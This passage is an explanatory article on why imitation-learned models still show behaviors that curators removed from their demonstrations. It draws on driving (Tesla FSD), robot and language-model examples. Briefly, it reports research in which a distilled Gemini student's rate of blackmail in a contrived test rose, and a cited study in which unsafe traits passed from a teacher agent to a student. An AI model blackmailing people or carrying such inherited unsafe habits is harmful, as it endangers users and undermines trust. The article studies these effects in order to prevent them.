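# Why models trained on curated expert demonstrations still show behaviors the curators removed

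## What deleting an example does to an imitator

Imitation learning trains a model to act by giving it records of an expert acting. Each record, called a demonstration, might be a commuter's drive across town, the motions of a robot arm controlled by a human operator, or a paid writer's answer to a customer's question. These records usually include behavior that developers don't want the model to learn, such as rolling through stop signs or flattering customers. Before training, a curator searches for and removes examples of this behavior (the excluded behavior), but the trained model often shows it anyway.

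Behavioral cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The model receives what the expert observed, such as a camera image of a junction, and learns to predict what the expert did next, such as pressing the brake. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no goal or score involved. Park and Levine note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) that large-scale robot control today relies mainly on this kind of imitation.

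Language models go through the same procedure under the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text; after many recipes, it can continue "preheat the oven to" with a plausible temperature. SFT continues the training with the same objective on example answers, such as a courteous letter paired with a request for help declining a wedding invitation. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of how developers train chat models on human feedback, points out that reinforcement-learning researchers call this step behavior cloning. Conversely, *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) classes behavioral cloning as a type of SFT. Its two examples are RT-1, which learned to map camera images and instructions to robot actions, and RT-2, which added pretraining on images and text from the web.

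Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data is a natural place to look for unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team does not extend this claim to other model families.

Often a teacher model writes the example answers and a student model trains on them. The student can copy its teacher's style without its skill, and whoever picks the examples doesn't control which of their properties the student learns. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts, and each ended up reasoning at about the same length as its teacher. But the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, which scored 27.0 on the CL-bench benchmark, produced the weakest student, at 19.7.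 The best student, at 22.8, had a mid-ranked teacher.

### The loss, and a weight of zero

Write s for the situation the expert faced, a for the action the expert took, and π(a|s) for the probability that the model gives to that action in that situation. Behavioral cloning adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log π(a|s)

The sum runs over all the demonstrations. An expert action adds nothing to the loss if the model already predicts it with certainty, 0.69 if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01, so the actions with the lowest predicted probability add the most. For a language model, s is the prompt plus the answer so far, and a is the next word or piece of a word. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on agents that learn the video game StarCraft II from recorded matches, uses the same formula for game moves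 and notes its similarity to language-model training.

Filtering puts a weight w in front of each term:

L = −Σ w(s,a) log π(a|s), where w is 0 or 1

Researchers in robotics and games set w by several rules. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, keep an action if they estimate that it is better than what the current model would do. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a cruder rule that keeps an example if the run it came from ended well enough. A curator who removes rolling stops by hand is using a third rule, but the arithmetic is the same.

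A model of this kind computes a raw score for each possible action and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives that a training step on one example moves each score in proportion to the gap between the action's target probability (1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for the others) and its current probability. Suppose a half-trained driving model, at a certain junction, gives 0.7 to rolling through, 0.2 to a full stop and 0.1 to keeping its speed. A demonstration of rolling raises the score for rolling by 0.3 times a small step size and lowers the other two by 0.2 and 0.1 times the same step size. A demonstration of a full stop raises the score for stopping by 0.8 and lowers the score for rolling by 0.7, scaled the same way. If the curator deletes the rolling clip, it moves no scores, so rolling stays at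 0.7 regardless of how it reached that probability.

Deleting an example of an unwanted behavior keeps the model from learning the behavior from that example, but doesn't train the model against it. Keeping the situation and replacing the response with an acceptable one does train against it, because raising the probability of the new response leaves less for other responses. The two methods are easy to confuse in practice because a search of the dataset won't find the excluded behavior after either one.

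A developer could also train the model directly against bad examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, call this negative learning, in contrast to the positive learning of SFT. They stress that its basic objective has no lower bound and reduces the probability of one answer without specifying what should replace it. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that the naive form of this training eventually ruins the model. SFT on filtered data avoids that danger by giving bad rollouts zero weight, but Le Roux and colleagues say this gives the model an incentive to stay closer to the source of the data, including its bad habits.

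### Three cases

How much a deletion achieves depends on what remains in the data around the gap.

Deleting bad examples works best when the data still contain a good response to the same situation. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the exact solution for a learner that is a lookup table, with a separate entry for each situation. In any situation that appears in the data, the learner reproduces the frequencies of the actions recorded there. If the data contain nineteen rolling stops and one full stop at a junction, deleting the nineteen reduces the learner's rate of rolling stops there from 95% to zero.

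In a neural network, a training step on one example also changes the predictions for similar examples. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small language models on 5,000 preferred answers and tracked the probability of a less preferred answer to the same question, which the models never trained on. It rose slightly before it fell. The two answers were similar enough (both were ordinary English, for example) that learning one at first made the other more likely too. Later, because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of the preferred answer lowered that of the other. The probability of random word strings, which resembled nothing in the training data, fell from the start. An excluded behavior therefore reliably becomes less likely when the training data include a good response to the same situation, though this may take a while and the two responses must differ in some way that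 the model picks up.

The imitator does worse when deleting an example also removes the situation from the data. The lookup table then has an empty entry, and the exact solution gives every action equal probability, including the excluded one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner in such a situation as "essentially forced to play an arbitrary policy". A neural network's choice is seldom arbitrary in that sense, because similar situations in the data and earlier training both influence it. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the influence of similar examples with handwritten digits, where a training step on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of the answer "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike.

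An experiment directly supports the contrast between deleting examples and replacing them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a Gemini student that picked up its teacher's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. Of 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing the teacher's answers on those prompts with answers from another model's training data removed the doubt, while dropping the prompts changed almost nothing.

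Deletion also shrinks the dataset, which makes the model worse at handling anything new. *AlphaStar Unplugged* dealt with this by training on all the recorded games and then fine-tuning on those of top players. This is sensible if the aim is to win, but it has a drawback for someone trying to exclude a behavior, because the model falls back on its earlier training, which now includes the weaker games.

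In the remaining case, which most people think of first, the filter misses some examples and the model learns from them in the usual way.

### A stop sign

Suppose a company has 1,000 clips of drivers at stop signs. In 950 of them the driver slows but rolls through, and the curator deletes them all, leaving 50 full stops. The dataset also holds 100,000 clips of drivers at yield signs, who correctly slow down and continue when the road is clear. At an unfamiliar stop sign, the learner might stop, as drivers do in the 50 clips, or slow down and continue, as they do in the 100,000.

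The effect of deleting clips of rolling stops depends on how far the learner treats a stop sign as a kind of yield sign. In a crude model, each stop-sign clip counts as one vote for what its driver did, and each yield-sign clip counts as a fraction k of a vote for slowing and continuing. The probability that the learner rolls through a stop sign is the share of votes for slowing and continuing.

| Weight k of one yield-sign clip | All clips kept | 950 rolling stops deleted | 950 rolling stops replaced by full stops |
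|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/10,000 | 95% | 17% | 1% |
| 1/2,000 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 1/100 | 97.5% | 95% | 50% |

If the learner tells the two signs apart perfectly, deletion does everything the curator hoped. If a yield-sign clip carries a hundredth of the weight of a stop-sign clip, deleting every rolling stop in the dataset lowers the rate at which the learner rolls through stop signs from 97.5% to 95%, a change nobody would notice on the road. Yield-sign clips outnumber the surviving full stops by 2,000 to 1, so after deletion the learner still rolls more often than it stops if a yield-sign clip carries more than one two-thousandth of the weight of a stop-sign clip. Replacement does better in every row where the signs overlap at all, because it also adds 950 examples of full stops.

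Nobody sets k by hand. It would be small for a clean red octagon in daylight and larger for a faded sign behind a branch, so good results on clean signs could reveal little about how the model handles the faded one. The vote also oversimplifies how a real network works. A real network learns which features matter, and fifty clips may be enough to tie stopping to the octagon. Still, cloned policies may rely on their nearest examples. Park and Levine suggest that heavy training helps robots partly because they then follow the closest recorded motion, though this is a hypothesis with indirect support.

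Some driving and robot models predict a number, such as a speed, instead of a probability for each action, so deletion affects them differently. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that when demonstrations disagree, a loss based on squared error favors their average and one based on absolute error favors their median. In the bottom row of the table, after deletion, a model trained with squared error would drive past the stop sign at about 95% of its usual yield-sign speed, which no driver in the data did at a stop sign, or perhaps anywhere.

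### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Let b be the base rate, the share of the original examples that show the excluded behavior, and let r be the filter's recall, the fraction of those examples that it catches. The filter removes a share br of the data and misses a share b(1−r). If it removes no good examples by mistake, the share of the kept data that still shows the behavior is:

b(1−r) / (1−br)

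If b = 5% of the examples are bad and curators remove r = 90% of those, bad examples make up 0.005 / 0.955 of the kept data, which is about 0.5%, or roughly one example in 190. Removing good examples by mistake raises this share, because it shrinks the kept data without removing any of the bad examples the curators missed.

A low base rate makes the filter look better than it is. In the invented stop-sign example, the base rate b is 95%, so 950 of 1,000 stops are rolling stops. The same filter, with 90% recall, would leave 95 of them beside the 50 full stops, and rolling stops would make up 66% of the remaining data. If the filter missed only one of the 950, they would make up 2%.

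Half a percent may or may not matter, but small shares of the data can have visible effects. In one mixture, Google DeepMind used Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts and another model's data for the rest, and the student's rate of blackmail in a contrived test scenario went up. The researchers had picked those 89 prompts because one of the models refused them, so a search for blackmail would probably not have flagged them. The bad examples that a filter misses are also unlikely to be a random sample of all the bad examples. One explanation Google DeepMind considers for failed filtering is that very mild instances of a trait get past the filter and the student generalizes from them to stronger ones.

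At r = 1 the formula gives zero, but it counts examples in the data and doesn't measure how the model behaves at a junction with no examples. The table above already assumes a perfect filter that removes all 950 rolling stops, and the learner in the bottom row still rolls through 95% of the time. Better detection cannot lower that rate. Only a change that affects behavior at the junction with no examples can, such as recording a full stop there or using a learner that separates the two signs more sharply.

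### Routes by which the behavior returns

- The chosen demonstrators share a habit that the curators did not notice or did not think to label, and the kept examples carry it.
- The kept examples contain correlated features, things that go along with the excluded behavior without being it, as slowing without halting does at yield signs.
- Through causal confusion, the learner relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause; this is one suspect when extra history makes a cloned policy worse, a puzzle that Park and Levine list.
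- A teacher model's traits reach the student through rollouts that look clean, as happened with unsafe habits in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026).
- Where the examples leave a matter open, the model falls back on its pretraining prior, the tendencies it acquired before the curator's data reached it.

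## Choosing the demonstrators

A habit that the chosen demonstrators share can enter the data before anyone deletes a single clip. Curators usually choose demonstrators for one quality: they want smooth drivers, robot operators who finish the task, or writers whose answers please customers. They get everything else those people do as well. Whether the choice thins out a particular habit depends on how differently the graders treat examples with the habit and examples without it:

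odds of the habit in passed examples = odds in all examples × (pass rate with the habit ÷ pass rate without it)

Grading for quality can make a habit more common than it was in the raw recordings. Suppose four drivers in five go slightly over the speed limit, which is odds of 4 to 1. Graders who don't notice speed pass both groups at the same rate, so speeders still make up four-fifths of the passed clips, however harshly the graders judge the steering. But if law-abiding drivers look hesitant beside the surrounding traffic, and graders therefore pass them only half as often, the odds double to 8 to 1 and the speeders' share rises to 89%.

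### Tesla's five-star drivers

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while the owner supervises. For years engineers wrote its driving rules by hand. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a move to a neural network that imitates human drivers (quoted in Greenspun, 2023). By early 2023 the project had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars (Teslarati reports 10 million clips).

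Isaacson worries that such a network would drive no better than the average person. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on it at Tesla, replied that the company used human data only where the driver had handled the situation well. Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Uber passengers give five stars for a calm, prompt ride. Few would deduct a star because the driver rolled through an empty junction at 3 mph instead of stopping, or drove 40 mph in a 35 mph zone, and a passenger late for a flight might prefer it. Passenger ratings are a sensible standard for comfort and general competence, but they are poor at detecting small, common violations.

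Rolling through stop signs, one of these violations, appears to be very common. In August 2023 Musk livestreamed a drive in version 12 of FSD, which he said contained no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said 0.5% of humans actually stop at stop signs. At that rate, there are 199 rolling stops for every full stop. If graders passed rolling stops a tenth as often as full stops, 95% of the stops in the resulting set would still be rolling. If they passed them a hundredth as often, 67% would be.

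The 0.5% figure comes from a remark made during a drive, and no method was given for it. In Notebookcheck's account of the same drive, *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first said 5% and his companion corrected him. Notebookcheck also describes the figure as the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at all stop signs, which is a stricter test than halting at any given one. But the argument also holds at 5%, the share of full stops in the previous section's invented clips, where about two-thirds of the clips left by a filter with 90% recall were still rolling stops.

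Musk also said during the drive that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. At one intersection, Kothari writes, the car slowed but did not stop, and drove over the painted stop marker. This is the closest thing in the public record to an excluded behavior returning in Tesla's learned driver. But the evidence is a single stop by unreleased software, seen in a pixelated video, and it is unclear what the special training involved.

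### Rolling stops that engineers wrote

Tesla's best-known rolling stops came from a software function named "rolling stop", so they are not evidence about imitation. The company released the function in October 2020, and Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it. The owner had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. There had to be no relevant moving cars near the intersection and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped fully.

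After two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled the software in January 2022. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Musk responded that "there were no safety issues" and that the car merely slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that an over-the-air update would disable the function and that later releases would not contain it.

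Engineers had decided that the car should copy a human habit and wrote it as a rule, which they later switched off. They could not have switched off a learned habit in the same way.

A larger recall followed in February 2023. It covered 362,758 vehicles, and the faults included incomplete stops, driving straight on from turn-only lanes and failing to follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). These sound like human habits too, but the recall doesn't distinguish what a network had learned from what engineers had programmed. It came six months before Musk showed version 12, and by his account version 11 still contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ code.

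### Faults that somebody saw and allowed

The formula at the start of this section accounts only for whether graders notice a habit, but sometimes their employer tells them to let it through. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarizes a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla annotators. According to that investigation, Tesla told some of them to disregard signs that ban U-turns or right turns on red. One former worker understood the aim to be a car that drives like a human rather than a robot following the rules.

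If this account is right, a Tesla that turns right past a "no turn on red" sign may be doing what its trainers intended. From outside, this looks the same as a failed filter, but better detection of bad clips won't help if the instructions classify them as good.

Speeding may belong in the same category. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers and a former self-driving engineer for an investigation published in May 2026. Five of them said FSD clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said labelers saw cars exceed limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Another recalled a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

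These clips show FSD's own driving but not how fast the human drivers were going in the clips that graders had passed, so they can't establish that the network learned to speed from people. "Mad Max" makes the clips harder to interpret, because an owner who selects an aggressive mode has requested some of the resulting behavior.

The labelers do give useful evidence about which faults the company pursued. Four of them said managers often launched projects in reaction to news reports or social media posts that showed FSD making a mistake. A car stopping on a railroad crossing makes a more memorable video than a car doing 43 in a 35 zone in a line of cars going the same speed.

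### The federal record

NHTSA has since opened an investigation into traffic violations under FSD and begun evaluating a separate petition about speeding. The counts below come from NHTSA's opening document for the investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), and its summary of the petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

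| | Investigation PE25012 | Petition DP26010 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 7, 2025 | October 9, 2026 |
| Alleged behavior | Running red lights, entering opposing lanes, using the wrong lane at intersections | Speeding in active school zones |
| Vehicles | 2,882,566 with FSD | About 1,000 robotaxis |
| Incidents at opening | 58 | 4 |
| Crashes | 14 | 0 |
| Injuries | 23 | 0 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 |

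By December 3, 2025, the count for the investigation had grown to 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under NHTSA's crash-reporting order and 4 media reports, according to the agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla then asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of the answers to February 23, 2026. Tesla had 8,313 records left to review by hand, at about 300 a day, and expected to need a further extension for its answers on individual incidents. Reuters still listed the investigation as active in May 2026. It is separate from an older inquiry into FSD crashes in poor visibility, which NHTSA has upgraded to an engineering analysis.

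Probably not much of the red-light running was copied from human drivers. In at least some of the incidents, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive on while the light was still red. Several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem. A habit learned from thousands of drivers should appear at many intersections, so a cluster at one looks more like the car misreading a particular signal. Some owners did complain that FSD failed to detect or display the signal correctly.

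Speeding is a better candidate for imitation, but it isn't among the violations listed in the 2025 investigation. The school-zone petition does concern speeding, and a driverless taxi has no owner at the wheel to choose an aggressive mode. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. When Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) appeared on October 13, NHTSA had not decided whether to grant the petition, and Tesla had not immediately commented. Such footage could result from a car copying human speeds or failing to read the sign. A few weeks earlier, Claims Journal had reported a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misread speed limits.

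### Tesla's position

Tesla defends some driving above the speed limit as correct. Its *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, says the company's network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and that a good grasp of traffic rules emerges from this learning. Tesla asks for an exemption that would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

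Tesla examined 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which FSD had exceeded the detected speed limit. FSD drove at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases. Either a network that had learned from ordinary drivers or one with a programmed allowance for traffic would behave this way. In both cases Tesla presents the speeding as appropriate, so the dispute is over whether it is a fault at all. The speeding in this sample is therefore not an excluded behavior in the sense used here.

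Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The company cautions that these comparisons are observational and don't control for weather, time of day or traffic density. Even a controlled comparison wouldn't show whether the car had learned human drivers' habits, because a car can crash less often than people do and still roll through stop signs as they do.

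To settle that question, an investigator would need to compare how often a behavior occurs in the clips that graders passed with how often the trained network shows it, holding owner settings constant and accounting for any programmed rules. In its December letter, NHTSA made eleven numbered requests to Tesla, including one for the causes and failure mechanisms, but it did not directly request training clips or their grades. For now, the stop sign behavior in the 2023 demonstration fits the inherited-habits explanation well, the speeding looks at least partly like policy, and the red-light behavior seems mostly to have other causes.

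### Pauses in robot demonstrations

Robotics is a clearer case because researchers can inspect both the demonstrations and the policy trained on them (the model that chooses the robot's actions). People usually record robot demonstrations by steering an arm remotely. When they stop to think, judge a distance or shift their grip on the controller, the recording keeps running. Each frame of the pause becomes a training example in which the expert looked at the scene and didn't move the arm.

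A person who pauses to think moves again when the thought is finished, but the camera doesn't record the thought. A policy that sees only the current image therefore has no signal that the pause should end. Suppose that at a certain pose the recordings contain nine motionless frames for every moving one. A policy that always takes the most probable action will stay still, and because the next image is identical, it will never move. A policy that samples actions according to their probabilities would escape after ten frames on average.

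Kim, Pertsch and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenVLA (2024), an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. When they prepared demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, they removed every frame in which the arm barely moved and the gripper did not change state. They called this step crucial because without it the policy learned to imitate the empty actions and froze indefinitely in certain positions. Chi and colleagues had reported in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) that two older methods often got stuck on real robots unless the pauses were removed from the training data. Their own method predicts a sequence of future actions at once, which helps it get past a short pause.

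Deleting the pauses works here for two reasons. First, pauses are visible in the action record, so a threshold on movement finds nearly all of them without anyone watching video. Second, the frame just after a pause shows the arm starting to move from almost the same position, so the data still contains a good response to that situation.

The threshold needs some care because a motionless arm may be closing its gripper or waiting for a cup to fill. The OpenVLA filter keeps the gripper frames for this reason. If a filter removed every pause, the robot would learn to pour without waiting for the cup to fill.

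### Demonstrators of mixed skill

Clumsiness is harder to cut out. An operator may approach a mug from a poor angle, overshoot and correct without making any single movement that looks wrong. The fault lies in the path as a whole, so a curator can't remove it by deleting a few frames.

Mandlekar and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of such operators in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which introduced the robomimic benchmark. For several simulated tasks, they collected 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator and 300 from six operators, two relatively poor, two adequate and two good. On one task, fitting a square nut over a peg, plain behavioral cloning succeeded in about 79% of attempts after training on the proficient operator's data and 53% after training on the larger, mixed set. A network with a memory of recent frames did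 better on both, at 84% and 78%.

Training on 50% more demonstrations, collected from more people, made the simple imitator considerably worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skill, though, because the six people also did the task in different ways, and a policy without memory may switch between them halfway through. The gap was much smaller for the network with memory, which suggests that this variety accounts for part of the loss.

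Later work tries to find harmful demonstrations by their effects. In *CUPID*, Agia and colleagues (2025) run a trained policy, record where it succeeds and fails, and estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the result. On robomimic tasks, they matched the best available policies with less than a third of the data. This is a good way to find clumsiness, because clumsiness causes failures. It would do little about an operator who always swings the arm too close to a bystander's hand but still gets the nut onto the peg, because a success score, like a star rating, doesn't measure that habit.

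### Overused words

Language models have verbal habits that most of their developers never asked for. The best known is overusing the word "delve". In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak and colleagues used the sudden rise of such words to estimate that language models helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

A popular but unproven explanation for models' overuse of "delve" is that they learned it from annotators. Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian in 2024 that the word is more common in the business English of Nigeria and other African countries where AI companies hire people to write and rate answers. The explanation rests on that overlap, and nobody has traced the word from particular annotators into a particular model.

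Juzek and Ward looked for the cause more systematically in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They identified 21 words that had probably become more frequent in scientific abstracts because of language models. They found no evidence that model architecture, the choice of algorithm or the training data was responsible. Their comparison of models was consistent with a role for human feedback, in which people rate competing answers. But volunteers who were shown texts reacted differently to "delve" than to the other words, so the most famous example may not be typical.

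Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), supports the feedback explanation more strongly. Juzek and Ward imitated the rating procedure and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words. Even if raters don't use these words themselves, the ratio in the formula is greater than one when they pass answers containing them slightly more often. Developers who choose fine-tuning answers by such ratings carry the preference into the demonstrations.

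*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related problem at Meta. Models had generated most of the data for the later stages of training, and early rounds contained too many emojis and exclamation points. The team wrote rules to remove or modify these examples. To correct an overly apologetic tone, they searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced the share of examples that contained them, since an apology is sometimes the right answer. Phrases are easy to find and count, but no search term will catch a tendency to give in when a user objects, because every sentence in such a response can be unobjectionable.

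### Checking the people and the graders

The easiest step a developer can take before training is to grade each example twice, once for overall quality and once against written rules, and to keep the two grades separate. In driving demonstrations, this prevents an otherwise good drive from making up for a rolling stop. Software can check many of the rules, for example by using a car's speed log to see whether it stopped completely. The rules should also record deliberate exceptions, such as an instruction to ignore a type of sign, so that anyone who later investigates the behavior can tell whether it was intended.

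It also helps to measure how often each demonstrator shows the behavior, as a share of the occasions when it was possible. Three rolling stops are a rate of 75% over four stop signs but 1% over three hundred. A small sample can also miss the behavior entirely. A driver who rolls through a quarter of all stop signs still has about a 6% chance of a clean record over ten of them.

Then somebody other than the original graders should check a random sample of what the graders passed. If 300 randomly chosen clips of stop signs contain no rolling stop, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate among the passed stop-sign clips is below about 1%. The sample has to come from places where the behavior could occur, so clips of highway driving can't be used to estimate the rate of rolling stops.

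Such a count may show that almost everyone has the habit. If only one driver in 200 stops fully, selecting commuters more strictly would leave very few examples, and those would come from an unusual group. The company would do better to pay drivers to stop fully at stop signs and record them.

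## Choosing what the learner observes

A car trained only on drivers who stop fully at every stop sign can still roll through some signs. A demonstration records what the expert did and what was in view, but not which part of the view the expert was responding to. The learner has to infer this, and it can settle on a wrong rule that fits every demonstration. So the developer's choice of inputs, such as which cameras to use, how many past frames to include and whether to add the car's speed, can change the learned behavior even if the demonstrations stay the same.

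### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The camera films both the road and the dashboard. Suppose it takes ten frames a second, and the driver sees a pedestrian and brakes for three seconds. The pedestrian, who is the reason for braking, appears in all 30 frames. If the light comes on one frame after the driver brakes, a learner that brakes whenever the light is on would be right in 29 of the 30 frames. The light is also easier to detect, because it is always in the same spot, while pedestrians vary in position, size and clothing.

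In the recordings, "brake when the dashboard's brake light is on" and "brake when a pedestrian steps out" are almost equally accurate rules. They give different results when the learner drives, because the light then responds to the learner's braking instead of the expert's. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so a learner that follows the light doesn't brake, and the light stays off. If the developer covers the dashboard, the learner can only use the pedestrian to decide when to brake, and it drives well.

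This is a case of causal confusion. According to de Haan and colleagues, its telltale sign is that a learner performs worse when it has more information.

The car example is a thought experiment. The actual experiments used five simulated tasks: MountainCar (rocking an underpowered car out of a valley), Hopper (making a one-legged robot hop forward) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Identical networks were trained on two versions of the same demonstrations. One version included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. The other replaced the number with random noise or left the symbol off the screen.

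The network without the extra signal approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the network with it needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse, so its prediction accuracy did not reveal the problem.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving result that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A learner that received the car's past positions scored 145 for distance driven and averaged 6.5 collisions, while one without them scored 269 and averaged 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the learner with past positions also did worse on the other measures, except for predicting held-out actions, where it did better.

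### What the recordings cannot settle

Statistical tests can fail to identify the misleading input. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input in MountainCar gave about the expert's action. The two real causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the added signal gave 0.65, so it looked more like a cause than one of the real ones did. A common refinement is to measure what each input adds when the previous state and action are already known. All three inputs then gave less than 0.03 bits, because in such a task the past almost completely determines the present. A curator using this test would have wrongly concluded that none of them caused the expert's actions.

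Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, show with linear algebra why more demonstrations may not help. Their example is a robot arm that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Let c be the cup's position along the counter and b the bowl's, and suppose the bowl is always 10 cm to the left, so that b = c − 10. The expert reaches for c. But every rule of the following form reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, whatever the value of w:

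reach = w·c + (1 − w)·(b + 10)

With w = 1 the robot reaches for the cup, and with w = 0 it reaches for a spot beside the bowl. If the bowl moves 30 cm and the cup stays put, the hand misses the cup by 30(1 − w) cm. A thousand more demonstrations with the same arrangement would not help determine w, but in this noise-free example, one with the bowl somewhere else would determine it.

De Haan and colleagues use experiments to find which input features cause the expert's actions. If there are n features and each either is or isn't a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They first train one network to imitate the expert under all of them, by switching off a random set of features at each training step and including in the network's input which ones are off. They then intervene, either by running the policy with different sets of features and recording the total score of each run, or by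 asking the expert what to do in the states where the different versions' actions differ most.

The method estimates how much each feature contributes on its own, which avoids testing every set of features. The 30 features used for Pong would give over a billion sets. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. On Pong and UpNDown, the method performed as well as a network that had never seen the extra signal. Expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games.

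The method depends on features that each describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the MountainCar features, the score after interventions fell from −137 to −145 with test runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For camera images, another network has to separate the features first, and it may do so badly.

### Copying the last action

Even if no dashboard indicator shows the expert's previous action, a learner that sees two successive frames can often infer it from the movement between them. Since an expert's successive actions are usually alike, repeating the last one is nearly always a good prediction. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. For example, a driver who waits at a red light and then sets off brakes for many steps, then uses the throttle for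 many steps. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong only at the step where the driver switches, which is the only step where the traffic light matters.

Developers still have good reason to include history, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. Wen and colleagues recreated this dilemma in six simulated robots by giving the learner joint positions but not velocities. They checked for copying by training a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.025 for the expert and 0.005 for the clone. The clone's right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and the robot fell over. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

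Their remedy adds an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. Training penalizes the policy for features that help the adversary. The adversary also receives the current action, so the policy is not penalized for keeping information that the two actions share. A second penalty limits the total information in the features. The table gives the average score per run.

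| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The second frame helped in five of the six tasks even without the remedy, so removing history would have been the wrong fix in these tasks. The remedy more than doubled the Walker2D score but left Humanoid far below its expert. On Hopper, the adversary alone raised the score from 293 to 683 while making the policy about ten times worse at predicting the expert's held-out actions. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant with image inputs, which most robots and cars use.

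### A stopped car that stays stopped

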